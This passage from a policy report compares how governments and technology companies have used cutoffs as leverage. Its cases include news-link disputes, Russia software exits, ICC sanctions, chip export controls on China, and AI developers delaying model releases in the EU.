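By late 2026 the two countries had nearly reversed positions. Australia had passed a law that punishes a platform for refusing to pay, and Canada was reportedly willing to exempt Meta. Comparing them in 2021 or 2023 would have given the wrong idea of which government was tougher. If Canada does give way, the trade talks will probably be a large part of the reason. A three-year news block had not been enough, and Canada has far more at stake in its trade with the United States than in news on Facebook.

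### What went with concessions

| Company and country | What the company wanted | What the government conceded | Likeliest reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, China | Unfiltered search | Nothing | The government considered censorship essential |
| Google, Spain | An end to the compulsory fee | The fee, after almost seven years | A new EU directive |
| Meta, Australia | Credit for its own deals with publishers | Amendments within days, but a tougher law in 2026 | A cheap request, made before the bill passed |
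| Meta, Canada | No payment for links | Nothing by November 2026, but reportedly an exemption under discussion | US trade talks, if the exemption happens |
| Apple, Britain | No access to encrypted backups | Reportedly, the order's reach over users abroad | US pressure |

Governments gave way most readily when they could still get most of what they wanted. Australian publishers were still paid after the amendments, as were Canadian publishers after the settlement with Google. China, by contrast, could not allow unfiltered search without giving up its censorship. Help from the US government seems to have mattered more than the withdrawal itself, at least in Britain and perhaps in Canada.

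The size of the loss was a poor predictor of whether a government would change its law. Publishers in Spain and Canada suffered measurable damage for years without the law changing, partly because the damage fell on small outlets and few ordinary users protested. Google made two threats that it never carried out, over search in Australia and news links in Canada, and both were followed by settlements it could accept. This fits the finding from sanctions research that threats often work better than the sanctions themselves, though two cases can't prove it.

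Losing an AI model is more disruptive than losing a news feed, but easier to repair. The sudden withdrawal of a model would stop companies' software that depends on it from working, which Facebook's news block did not do. Businesses can usually switch to another developer's model, though, whereas Canadian publishers found no other platform that could replace the audience they lost on Facebook.

The developer also risks more. Meta lost little by blocking news because people kept using Facebook and seeing its advertisements. A developer that sells subscriptions and API access loses that income as soon as it stops the service, unless it withholds only one product or feature, as Apple did in Britain and Apple and Meta have done with AI products in the EU.

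Australia's new levy would be hard to adapt to AI. The law does not cover AI platforms, according to AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026). A government could tax Google's advertising to discourage it from withholding a Gemini model, because Google would still be selling advertisements in that country. But a company like Anthropic, which mainly sells access to its models, would leave much less revenue to tax if it withdrew them.

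## What do sanctions and export controls on technology show?

A government that cuts off technology may want to deny the target a capability, change the target's policy, or both. A cutoff can leave a country years behind in chips without winning any concession from its government, or win a concession before anyone has lost much. Each case below is therefore judged separately on denial and on policy change.

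### Software exits from Russia

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Within two weeks, Oracle had suspended its operations in Russia. By then SAP, Microsoft and Adobe had also stopped new sales there, and Amazon's cloud business had stopped taking new Russian customers. Sanctions required only some of these steps. The companies also wanted to distance themselves from the war, and payments from Russian banks had become difficult.

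Most existing customers kept what they had bought. Pressure on them grew in December 2023, when the EU banned the supply of business-management and industrial-design software to Russian companies and the Russian government. In March 2024, Microsoft began telling Russian businesses that they would lose many of its cloud products.

The exits hurt cloud users most. A cloud service stops when the provider closes the account, while a program installed on a company's own computers keeps running, but without security updates or support. Similarly, a provider can cut off access to a closed AI model, but an open-weight model that users have already downloaded keeps working.

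In March 2022 President Putin barred state bodies and many state-owned companies from buying foreign software for critical infrastructure without permission. He also banned them from using it there from January 2025. Demand for Russian products such as the Astra Linux operating system and 1C's accounting software grew quickly. The Russian government had been promoting domestic software since the mid-2010s with modest results, but then foreign companies left, which removed much of the competition.

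The exits denied Russia some capabilities, mainly cloud services and specialised engineering tools, and made others more expensive or less secure. They did not end the war, but software was a small part of a very large set of sanctions, so this is weak evidence of whether a software cutoff could win a smaller concession.

### The International Criminal Court

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. American companies that serve a person under these sanctions risk fines, and their staff risk prison. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* recounts a May 2025 Associated Press report that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

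Microsoft told Danish media that it had never suspended its services to the court, and that it had stayed in contact with the court during the steps that led to the "disconnection of its sanctioned official". The company's president, Brad Smith, told journalists the same, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Microsoft later apologised to a UK Parliament committee for an inaccuracy in its evidence about the episode, but maintained that the court made the decisions about user access, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. Both sides agree that one official lost an account and that the court kept its service, but they disagree about who was responsible.

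The sanctions slowed the prosecutor's office for a few months, because staff did not know what they could legally do, but investigations continued. In October 2025 the court also confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German state. The move covers about 1,800 workstations, according to Open Source For You's *International Criminal Court drops Microsoft 365 for open source openDesk platform* (2025). The ICC's head of IT said the court had to reduce its dependence "even if this is expensive, inefficient and inconvenient in the short term", as Brussels Signal (2025) reported.

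New office software solves only part of the problem, because the prosecutor's office also stores and analyses evidence on a platform from Relativity, a Chicago company, under a five-year contract the court signed in 2022. Moving criminal evidence to a new system is much harder than moving email.

The United States wants the court to give up its jurisdiction over citizens of countries that have not joined it, including Americans and Israelis. The court had not done so by the end of November 2026, although the United States had extended the sanctions to several judges and, in August, to the court's president. On 9 October the United States announced sanctions on the whole court. They will penalize companies and individuals that provide services to the court, and will take effect on 7 April 2027 unless the two sides reach an agreement.

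The ultimatum may get more than the earlier sanctions did. Van den Berg (2026) reports in *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* that the court's members were unlikely to agree on reforms at their annual meeting. But several diplomats said privately that members could clarify the court's power to prosecute sitting leaders of non-member countries, one of Washington's main complaints. Court-wide sanctions would also cut off far more than an email account, since the ICC uses American technology for almost everything it does.

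But the United States has weakened its bargaining position. Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to dismantle the International Criminal Court "piece by piece" until it no longer threatened Americans, according to AFP's *The US hits the ICC with sweeping sanctions* (2026). If the court's members believe the United States will try to destroy it whatever they concede, they have little reason to concede anything.

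### Nayara Energy

Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, owns nearly half of Nayara Energy, which runs a large oil refinery in India. The EU imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July 2025 as part of its effort to reduce Russia's oil income. Later that month Microsoft suspended Nayara's email, Teams software and other services. Nayara complained that it was locked out of its own data even though it had paid for its licences in full, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025).

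Neither Indian nor American law required the suspension, but Microsoft has a large business in the EU and may have feared breaking European law through its subsidiaries there. Nayara sued in Delhi and reportedly moved its email to an Indian provider, Rediff. Rediff (2025) reported that the court sent Microsoft a formal notice on 28 July and that Microsoft restored the services on the morning of 30 July, before the hearing. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* reported that Microsoft said it was committed to its customers in India and was still in talks with the EU.

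*Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*, by Thyagarajan, reports that Nayara withdrew its case. The judge therefore never ruled on whether Microsoft could cut off an Indian customer because of a European law, although Nayara said the court had decided in its favour.

Nayara reduced its output that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. The software cutoff denied the refinery very little, and there is no sign that it changed Nayara's ownership or its business with Russia. Microsoft, however, restored its services. A company that obeys one government's sanctions can face a court order in another country, and India is too big a market for Microsoft to ignore its courts.

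### Encryption

In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, because its intelligence services wanted to keep reading foreign communications. American companies could easily export only software with short keys, typically 40 bits long, which allow about a trillion possible keys. In 1995 a French researcher used about 120 ordinary workstations to break a 40-bit key from the export version of the Netscape browser in about eight days.

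The Clinton administration then tried to use export permission as leverage over American companies. From the end of 1996, a company could export 56-bit encryption products for two years if it promised to develop "key recovery", a system that would let the authorities obtain users' keys. Many companies made plans to develop it, but key recovery never became standard. In January 2000 the government dropped most of the restrictions and let companies export ordinary commercial products with keys of any length after a single technical review.

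For several years, export controls on encryption kept strong encryption from users abroad who made no effort to avoid the controls. Millions of ordinary people used weak encryption because it came with their American browsers. Governments and criminals who wanted strong encryption could still get it. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the controls failed, because knowledge of encryption spread through academic papers and open-source software while industry pressed for the controls to be removed, and they are right about the long run.

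In 2015, long after the policy had ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted those weak keys and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them. This put Americans at risk as well. The encryption case is a better guide to small open-weight AI models than to the largest ones, which need expensive hardware.

### Satellite navigation

The United States built the Global Positioning System (GPS) for its armed forces and deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. President Clinton ended this practice in May 2000 and said civilian users could now find their position up to ten times more precisely. The United States kept the ability to deny the signal in a particular region during a crisis.

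European governments approved the development of their own satellite navigation system, Galileo, in March 2002, a few months after the US Defense Department wrote to them to object. Galileo began offering services in December 2016. EU regulations set aside about €19.5 billion for Galileo and a smaller companion system from 2007 to 2027. Russia restored its GLONASS system to full strength in 2011 after a decade of neglect, and China completed global coverage with BeiDou in 2020. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost of the three systems at tens of billions of dollars.

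Some argue that the mere possibility of being denied GPS was enough to make allies and rivals build alternatives. It clearly mattered, but it was not the only reason. The Soviet Union launched the first GLONASS satellite in 1982, and any major military power would want navigation that an enemy cannot switch off. European governments also wanted work for their space industries.

The US gained little from its control over GPS. It denied civilians some accuracy for a time, and it failed to talk its allies out of building a rival system, Galileo. In 2004 it persuaded the EU to change Galileo's signals so that the US military could jam them without jamming its own, but it did this through negotiation, not by threatening to cut off GPS. In 2007 it announced that its next generation of satellites would be unable to degrade the civilian signal.

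Europe needed almost 15 years to go from approving Galileo, its satellite navigation system, to offering a service. A government that starts building a substitute after a scare stays dependent for years, and the country with the original system can still use that dependence as leverage. AI changes much faster than satellite navigation, so a substitute that took 15 years would be obsolete by the time it was ready. But governments can buy or download a rival AI model in an afternoon, which nobody could do with a constellation of satellites.

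### Chip controls on China

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and it tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. The controls aim to deny China computing power that it could use for weapons, intelligence and frontier AI. Washington did not ask Beijing to change any policy in return for the chips, so the only test of the controls, judged by their original aim, is whether they deny China that computing power.

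#### How many chips get through

The best public estimate of smuggling is *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, which measures computing power in units of one Nvidia H100, a leading chip from 2022. It uses two methods. The first adds up chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing from legal supply chains, then corrects for false allegations and undetected smuggling. This gives the equivalent of about 530,000 H100s. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each one handles, which gives about 700,000. The two estimates are roughly similar, as they should be, since every smuggled chip has to leave the legal market and reach a buyer.

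Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Known allegations alone cover almost 300,000. China had obtained about another 1.2 million legally or from its own factories, so by the central estimate smuggling increased its supply by roughly half.

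The 660,000 smuggled H100s were a serious leak in export controls, but they made up only about 3% of the world's AI computing power. Smuggled chips also cost more, often 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

Tighter controls probably made smuggling more attractive. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. The Financial Times, cited by Epoch AI, reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of AI chips over the next three months, and that Nvidia's much more powerful B200 was especially popular.

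Nvidia long denied that smuggling was a real problem. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he now believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that denies wrongdoing, in June 2025. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Huang said that Nvidia had not knowingly diverted chips or broken export rules and had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled any.

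Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries. US export rules generally allowed this until the Commerce Department began to restrict it in November 2026. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total, including these rentals, at about 2.8 million H100s, or some 14% of the world's supply.

#### What China can make for itself

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is growing fast but remains far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates their output as follows:

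| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei will make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, but they will provide less than 4% as much total computing power. These figures overstate what Chinese industry can make on its own, because many of Huawei's chips contain foreign parts that it stockpiled or smuggled in.

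The main obstacle to Huawei's chip production in 2026 is the supply of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Chinese factories will make much more of this memory by then, but the main obstacle will then be a lack of the most advanced lithography machines, which export controls keep out of China. Without them, Chinese factories cannot fit as many transistors on a chip as Nvidia's supplier in Taiwan can. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

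SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives a more optimistic forecast for China. It estimates that SMIC, the country's largest chip manufacturer, will raise its advanced capacity from 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, enough to supply a large domestic market. This forecast covers processors but not the memory they need, so it doesn't contradict Epoch AI's. China could have millions of processors but too little memory to turn them all into working AI chips.

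The controls have also given Huawei customers. Beijing had been trying to build a domestic chip industry since well before 2022, but the controls led companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to buy Chinese chips that they might otherwise have ignored. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market collapses, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

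#### Why the models are closer than the chips

China trails the United States in AI models by much less than it trails Nvidia in chip output. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which found that the gap between the two countries' models had narrowed significantly in a year. In July 2026 the gap was still considerable on hard cybersecurity tasks. The Chinese model Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models succeeded six or seven times.

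Public comparisons generally put the Chinese lag at months, which is surprisingly short by a rough calculation. Better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, according to research cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. A Chinese developer with the same algorithms as its American rival but an eighth of the computing power would therefore need three halvings, or about two years, to match the rival's present model.

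There are several possible reasons. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) suggests that Chinese developers may use their chips more efficiently because the controls gave them a strong incentive to do so. They may also learn from American models through distillation. And a country with little computing power can still concentrate enough of it in one place to train a good model. The shortage then limits how many experiments its developers can run and how many customers they can serve. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

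#### The case for delay

Supporters of the controls think they are worthwhile even if China does not give in. They argue that a lead of even a year or two is valuable while AI is improving quickly, because the country with the best models can find and repair its own security flaws first, use AI to speed up further research, and have more time to make powerful systems safe. The Carnegie Endowment explains that people who expect sudden breakthroughs soon tend to favour controls, because a short delay at the right moment could matter a great deal. People who expect AI to spread through the economy over decades see much less value in controls.

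On this view, export controls should be judged by comparing China's actual computing power with what it would have if it could have bought all the chips it wanted. A leak of 660,000 H100s is small compared with what Nvidia would have sold legally. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s, a more powerful Nvidia chip, would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as it could get from Chinese suppliers in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

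*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), however, argues that the controls have not produced a lasting advantage, because Chinese companies stockpiled chips, rented them through the cloud and sped up innovation. It cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no evidence that controls had hindered innovation among those affected. But a company can innovate and still be unable to manufacture enough chips. Huawei, for example, has found clever ways to connect hundreds of weaker chips into one system, but it still produces a small fraction of Nvidia's computing power.

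US chip controls have been fairly effective at denying China large amounts of computing power, but much less effective at denying it good models. Whether delaying China was worthwhile depends on what the United States does with its lead, and on whether Huawei, shielded from foreign competition, becomes a serious competitor in the 2030s. The danger from Huawei is real but distant, while the chip shortage is already limiting Chinese developers. On present evidence, the case for delay is stronger than the case that the controls have backfired.

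#### Licences as bargaining chips

From 2025 Washington also used chip controls to bargain. That April, during a tariff war, China restricted exports of rare-earth minerals and magnets, which American carmakers and arms manufacturers need. In late May the Commerce Department told the three main suppliers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China. It lifted the requirement in early July, after China had agreed to allow more rare-earth exports. Later that month the department allowed H20 sales to resume, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of the same deal.

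These controls helped change a Chinese policy, but only one that China had adopted a few months earlier as leverage in the same dispute. China's threat worked at least as well, since the United States gave up restrictions it had justified on national security grounds. When a government trades away such a restriction, other countries may reasonably doubt that the security risk was ever very serious.

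The H20 then lost most of its value in negotiations, because the United States could no longer threaten China with the loss of a chip it was turning down. China had bought nearly $18 billion worth before the US ban. After the United States lifted its restriction, China restricted imports of the chip, Epoch AI notes. Beijing apparently preferred to protect the market for Chinese chips, even if that meant a shortage.

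The United States got more from the United Arab Emirates, a friendly country with plenty of money and no chip industry of its own. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the UAE accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for American technology, including a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus. The United States offered a large benefit that the UAE could not easily get elsewhere, and asked it to give up something its government could do without.

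## Have AI developers changed European rules by holding models back?

The most direct threat by an AI developer to leave a large market came from OpenAI in May 2023, while the European Union was negotiating the AI Act, its main law on AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in London that the company would try to comply but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. He objected mainly to the draft's "high risk" category, which carried strict duties and might have covered ChatGPT and GPT-4 (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*). He also called the law "not inherently flawed", so his remark was milder than the headlines about it.

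European politicians treated it as an ultimatum anyway. The EU's industry commissioner, Thierry Breton, replied the next day that there was "no point in attempting blackmail", according to Malay Mail (2023). Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who had worked on the law, also spoke of blackmail, The Decoder (2023) reported. On 26 May, two days after the original remark, Altman wrote that OpenAI "of course" had no plans to leave, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says OpenAI has no plans to leave the EU* (2023).

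The threat was never very believable. The Decoder pointed out that leaving would have handed Google a market of several hundred million people, and only a month earlier OpenAI had changed its privacy information and settings to get ChatGPT back into Italy. In the bargaining model, p was low, and because the threat was public, giving way to it was politically harder.

### OpenAI's requests and the final AI Act

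OpenAI had been making its case privately for almost a year. Its staff met European Commission officials in June 2022 and sent them a seven-page paper that September, according to documents that Perrigo (2023) published in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. The law that the EU adopted in 2024 matches most of the paper's requests:

| What OpenAI asked for in 2022 | The AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
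|---|---|
| General-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not be high-risk by default | They are not. A system's use, such as screening job applicants, makes it high-risk |
| The EU should drop an amendment that made a system high-risk if its output could pass for human work, and rely on labelling | No such amendment, but duties to label AI-generated content and tell people when they are dealing with an AI |
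| Minor uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions for a teacher to check, should be exempt | An exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks that pose no significant risk |
| Developers should be able to make quick safety updates without a long official assessment | No official assessment of general-purpose models before release |

"They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo. But the law also contains duties that did not exist when OpenAI began lobbying. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. If they used more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model, they must also test it against attacks and report serious incidents, as AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models* (2026) explains. These duties also bind foreign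 developers that put a model on the European market. The Commission's first draft, from 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models, so OpenAI's obligations grew over the whole negotiation, though they are still much lighter than those a blanket high-risk label would have imposed.

Lobbying probably explains part of that difference, but OpenAI's influence is hard to separate from that of Microsoft and Google, which had lobbied for the same change. OpenAI's argument was also reasonable, since the same model can draft a poem or reject a loan application, and only the second use looks high-risk.

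Altman's threat does very little to explain why OpenAI was spared the high-risk label. SiliconANGLE reported that the month before he spoke, lawmakers had added separate rules for companies building foundation models, an earlier name for general-purpose models, so the compromise was already taking shape. OpenAI told Perrigo that it supported the new category for these models.

Perrigo compared OpenAI's paper with the Parliament's June 2023 text, which then went through months of bargaining with national governments. In November France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties for foundation models with codes of conduct, partly to protect European developers such as the French company Mistral. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman the same month, and Reuters' *Sam Altman’s ouster brings EU regulatory debates into the limelight* (2023) quoted the view that Europe could not rely on "voluntary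 agreements brokered by visionary leaders". The binding duties survived. By then the strongest push to remove them came from European governments rather than from an American company threatening to leave.

### Meta's multimodal Llama models

Meta held models back from the EU. In July 2024 it said it would release a multimodal version of Llama, its family of open-weight models, everywhere except the EU, because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". A multimodal model works with images, audio or video as well as text. Meta still planned to offer Europeans its next text-only model.

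Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that Meta's problem was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, rather than the AI Act. In May, Meta had announced that it would train models on public posts by European users of Facebook and Instagram, and had sent more than two billion notifications with a way to opt out. Regulators made it pause the plan in June and sent it dozens of questions a couple of weeks later. Meta complained that it had briefed them months in advance and received little feedback, and that Google and OpenAI were already training on European data. It planned to release the new model in Britain, which has nearly the same privacy law, because it saw less uncertainty there.

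National authorities enforce the GDPR, so the European Commission was not Meta's main opponent in this dispute. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which takes the lead on Meta, did not immediately respond to Axios.

Meta could not geoblock a model that anyone can copy, so it restricted use through the licence. The terms for Llama 3.2, released that September, did not license the multimodal models to people or companies based in the EU, although Europeans could use products that others had built with them. A large European company would take such a clause seriously, but an individual could download a copy and ignore it.

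Meta faced a real legal risk, as the Irish regulator had fined it €1.2 billion in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. But it was also campaigning, and in September 2024 it joined Ericsson, Spotify and others in an open letter that asked the EU for faster and more consistent decisions on using data to train AI. Whatever Meta's original reason for withholding the models, it could now cite their absence as an example of what Europe stood to lose.

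Meta then got much of what it wanted without any change in the law. In December 2024 the board of European privacy regulators accepted that companies may, under certain conditions, train models on personal data without asking for consent. In May 2025 the Irish regulator let Meta start training on public posts, after the company had made it easier for users to object. Meta's decision to withhold Llama models may have added some urgency, but regulators would have had to decide whether such training was legal anyway, because they had already stopped Meta's training and every other large developer needed the same answer.

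### Apple's AI features

Apple has delayed AI products in the EU twice, both times because of the Digital Markets Act (DMA). This law requires the largest technology platforms to let rivals compete fairly on them. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or 20% for repeat offenders, according to DW.

The first delay, in June 2024, covered two screen-sharing functions and Apple Intelligence, which can summarise emails and create custom emojis. Apple said that the DMA's interoperability rules, which require it to open functions of its devices to other companies' products, could force it to weaken users' privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, called this a "stunning, open declaration" that Apple was disabling competition (Engadget, *EU competition chief jabs at Apple from both sides over AI delay*). According to Silicon Republic, she summed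 up Apple's position as deploying AI only "where we're not obliged to enable competition". Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones in spring 2025. The EU had not changed the DMA, and the Commission had just given Apple more detailed instructions on opening its devices to competitors.

The second delay concerns Siri AI, a rebuilt version of Apple's voice assistant. Apple announced on 8 June, in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), that the assistant would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's software, and gave no launch date. Apple said regulators wanted it to give any virtual assistant direct access to users' private data and control over other apps as soon as Siri AI launched. It had proposed an intermediary program, the Trusted System Agent, through which rival assistants could safely use the same functions. It wanted to launch Siri AI first and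 phase in the intermediary over 18 months, but the Commission refused.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier answered that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", because nothing in the DMA stops a company from introducing new products (Newsday, 2026). He also said that an exemption would deny other AI assistants an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users, and that EU law was "non-negotiable" (AP, 2026). PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission did not intend to weaken or revise the DMA in response to Apple's objections.

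Apple and Regnier were addressing different points. The DMA does not forbid Siri AI, but it attaches a condition to the launch that Apple considers dangerous or too costly. The choice of devices supports Apple's claim that it withheld the assistant because of the law. The Commission has brought the iPhone and iPad operating systems under the DMA's strictest rules, but not those of the Mac and Vision Pro, where European users can still have Siri AI.

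But Apple also offered to launch the product if the Commission accepted an 18-month transition, and it publicly blamed regulators by name when they refused. That comes closer to leverage than anything Meta or OpenAI did in Europe, but it is weak leverage because iPhone owners in the EU can still install ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. They mainly lose an assistant that can act across their other apps, and Apple loses a reason for them to buy a new phone.

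### How often developers hold models back

Famous cases are weak evidence of how common such delays are. In June 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, published *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study of 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compared when each release reached the EU and Britain with when it reached the United States.

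| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| All releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | About 26% | About 15% |
| Delay in getting the highest-ranked model of the time | 71 days for Claude 3 Opus, on the web only | None |

Nearly nine in ten releases therefore reached the EU at the same time as the United States. Even the 71-day wait for Claude 3 Opus applied only to the Claude website, which Anthropic had not yet opened to people in the EU. European software companies could use the model through Anthropic's API from the first day.

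GovAI found 68 cases of delay or non-release. That total seems to count the EU and Britain separately, since 11% of 375 (about 41) plus 7% (about 26) comes close to 68. GovAI attributed 56 of the cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. Data protection law, especially its limits on training with personal data, was the main regulatory barrier. It affected images, audio and live video more than text.

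The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, though the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) had linked one OpenAI delay to it. The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the study, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, when it gained the power to fine developers or, in extreme cases, take a model off the market. Developers may also gain less from withholding a model than they expect. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover even models that a company never releases publicly.

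Delays became rarer over time. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or Britain, though they limited several specialised models to trusted access. GovAI suggests that developers had built up their legal departments and had more reason to sell everywhere, and that regulators had clarified how privacy law applies to AI. It adds that US national security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation.

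#### Why the study cannot reveal intent

GovAI assigned causes "tentatively" from public sources, which for most releases means relying heavily on what the companies and journalists said at the time. A company that hopes to get a privacy law changed will cite the same legal risk as one that only fears a fine, so GovAI would attribute both delays to regulation.

The figure of 56 could also be too high, because a company that is short of chips may blame EU rules instead. The difference between the EU and Britain does not settle the motive either. GovAI attributes it to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of the rules, which fits legal caution, but a company that wanted to pressure a regulator would also pick the stricter one.

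Other evidence also suggests that developers usually hold products back out of caution. In 2024 Meta tested facial recognition to fight scams and hacked accounts, but excluded the EU, Britain, Texas and Illinois from the identity-checking part, according to Taylor Wessing. Texas and Illinois have strict laws on biometric data, and Meta was probably not trying to put pressure on Illinois. Stronger evidence comes from early 2026, when the four developers released everything on time even though the EU was debating changes to both its privacy law and the AI Act, and pressure would have been unusually valuable. Apple announced its Siri delay a week after the study period ended, but it is not one of the four companies.

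### Why the EU eased its AI rules

The EU began to scale back its plans to regulate AI in February 2025, when the Commission withdrew its draft AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. The EU has since postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2028.

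If withholding had caused this, the EU should have eased the rules that developers were withholding products over. For the most part it eased others:

| Rules | What developers did | What the EU did |
|---|---|---|
| DMA | Apple delayed Apple Intelligence and Siri AI | Gave no exemption, as of June 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk uses | OpenAI threatened to leave in 2023, then withdrew the threat | Postponed them by 12 to 16 months |
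| AI Act, general-purpose models | Little or no withholding | Applied them on schedule from August 2025 |
| GDPR | Meta withheld Llama models, and other developers delayed releases | Clarified the rules, then proposed to relax them |

The high-risk rules mostly burden companies that build or use AI for particular purposes, many of them European. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The EU also had a practical reason to wait, which would have existed even if every American model had arrived in Europe on time. Sage IT (2026), a technology consultancy, points out that the technical standards companies needed to comply were unfinished and that several countries had not yet named authorities to enforce the rules. eTrade for all similarly reads the 16-month delay as a sign that the EU's capacity to regulate had fallen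 behind its ambitions.

The political will for the change came from concern about competitiveness. *Becoming Ungovernable* traces the change to two reports on the European economy by former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi, and to a November 2024 declaration in which EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution". Both reports came out before Donald Trump won the US election that month, so American pressure cannot have started the process.

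US trade pressure may well have sped up the EU's retreat on regulation. The Commission withdrew the liability directive in the same week that US Vice President JD Vance attacked European regulation at an AI summit in Paris. In August 2025 the EU promised in a trade agreement to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". Days after the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in Brussels that the EU would have to change its digital rules to get lower steel tariffs. European officials denied that they were acting under pressure, but they would have denied it whether or not it was true. Lutnick and Vance were mainly attacking the Digital Markets Act and the EU's rules for online platforms, which the omnibus left largely alone, so trade pressure explains the timing of the retreat better than its content.

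The retreat was also only partial. While postponing the high-risk rules, the EU added a ban on AI systems that make intimate images of real people without their consent. It is reviewing its copyright rules too. Markeviciute (2026) warns in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that applying these rules too rigidly could make the most advanced models harder to get in Europe.

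The strongest case that withholding has influenced European rules concerns the GDPR. The omnibus would make it easier to train AI on personal data, as Meta had asked, and the European Parliament was still considering the change in July 2026. Supporters of such a change can cite missing products as concrete examples. John Lidiard, a GovAI researcher, told Markeviciute that policymakers should consider delays in access when designing and applying AI rules. A delay can therefore influence a law even if the company behind it only wanted to avoid a fine. But European developers such as Mistral must follow the same privacy law and would benefit from the same change, so the Commission had reason to propose it even without pressure from Meta.

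## When should a state bar a foreign AI model, and do bans work?

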